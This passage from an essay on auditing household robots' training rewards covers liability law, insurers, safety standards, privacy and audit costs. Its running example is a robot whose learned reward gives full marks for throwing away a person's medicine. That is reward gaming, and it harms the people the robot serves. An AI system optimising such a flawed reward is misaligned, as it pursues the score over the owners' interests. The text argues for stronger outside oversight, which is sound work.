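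This directive may give outsiders their best chance to examine a training reward. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. In the case of the pills, the relevant evidence could well include training scores. But few people will sue over a box of tablets, and disclosure comes only after the damage has occurred.

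It is less clear whether a separate supplier of the reward model is liable. The directive covers makers of components, including software integrated into a product or connected to it. A reward model that helps train the policy but does not ship with the robot fits that description poorly. The robot maker may have to pay first and then recover the money under its contract with the supplier. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists the division of responsibility among model developers, integrators and operators as an open problem.

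An insurer can act earlier than a court. It could ask for a reward report and an audit before it agrees to cover a maker, and charge more if the maker doesn't provide them. Insurers also see claims from many customers, and might notice a series of claims for lost medicine after an update to the robots' control policy.

### Standards and American consumer law

ISO 13482:2014 is the international safety standard for personal care robots, and a revision is meant to widen its scope to service robots generally. UL 3300, a North American standard, covers consumer and service robots. Both deal mainly with hazards to people, such as collisions, instability and electrical faults. The 2014 ISO standard has no test for which behaviors earn a learned reward, and UL 3300 is aimed at the finished machine. It is not yet clear whether the revised ISO standard will lead assessors to ask for training records.

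An assessor could ask this during a third-party safety assessment, which *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes as a review of design documents or source code, followed by practical tests. The paper also gives an example very similar to the pills, of a rubbish-collecting robot that picks up a person's medical supplies. Methods for going beyond such an assessment are immature. *ARC* (2026), a small firm's proposal for certifying autonomous robots, lists audit logs, proof of the software version, scoring and agreement between raters among the parts that still need specifying.

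In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve household robots before sale. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must promptly report any defect it learns of that could create a substantial risk of injury. The commission can order a recall and demand records, including training records in an investigation, but these powers depend on danger to people. A robot that throws away heart medicine might meet that condition, but one that throws away a letter would not. It is unsettled whether a reward that favours dangerous behaviour is a reportable defect if no robot has yet behaved that way.

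### Objections to outside audits

An auditor can learn most of what matters about a reward by submitting videos and reading the scores, without the weights or the training data. Companies may still object that the reward is a trade secret, because it may have taken years of labelling to build and a competitor with unlimited access could copy the model from its scores. A contract can cap the number of queries and bar the auditor from working for rivals. The Machinery Regulation already obliges those who apply it to keep trade secrets confidential, unless disclosure is in the public interest. The maker can't reasonably keep the audit's results secret, such as how often a robot received full marks after throwing away medicine.

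Privacy is a more serious difficulty. Video from a home can show prescriptions, letters, children and guests who never agreed to anything. In Europe, data protection law covers a company that collects such video, even though the filming happens in a private home. Most of the audit can use staged kitchens and paid volunteers instead of customers' video. After an accident, the owner can release a short clip, which the auditor views on the maker's system, so that only labels and scores leave that system. Blurring faces also helps, but it changes the picture, so the auditor has to check on staged video that blurring doesn't change the score. Staged kitchens will miss some of the surprises in real ones, but that loss is probably worth accepting where the alternative is to copy a family's recordings to another company.

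The cost depends on how often a maker repeats the audit. If an attempt takes three minutes, 500 attempts take 25 hours of robot time. If two people each spend two minutes labelling every attempt, they need about 33 hours in total. A company that sells $20,000 robots can easily afford that, but auditing 20 chores every month would take about 8,000 hours of labelling a year, or more than four full-time jobs. A sensible scheme would reserve full audits for chores that involve medicine, glass, heat or disposal, and spot-check the rest. Small developers could share the work as they do in RoboArena, where a developer earns a credit for an evaluation of its own policy each time it evaluates someone else's.

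An audit should check the reward as well as the finished robot's behaviour. The best objection is that only behaviour matters, since a bad reward does no harm if the robot is safe and a good one doesn't excuse a dangerous robot. Tests of the finished robot are necessary, and they also catch faults that came from demonstrations or hardware, but they are slow at finding rare accidents. Ruling out damage at a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, while an auditor with access to the reward can stage 50 videos of pills going into a bin and score them in an afternoon. A high score doesn't prove that the robot will throw pills away, but testers can use it to decide which test kitchen to build next.

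Access to the reward also matters after an accident. If the score fell when the robot broke a glass, more practice will probably help, but if the score rose, more practice will make another accident more likely. A maker that tests only behaviour can't tell whether the score rose or fell. Testing the finished product is probably enough for a robot that folds laundry on a clear table, but it isn't enough for one that decides what to throw away.
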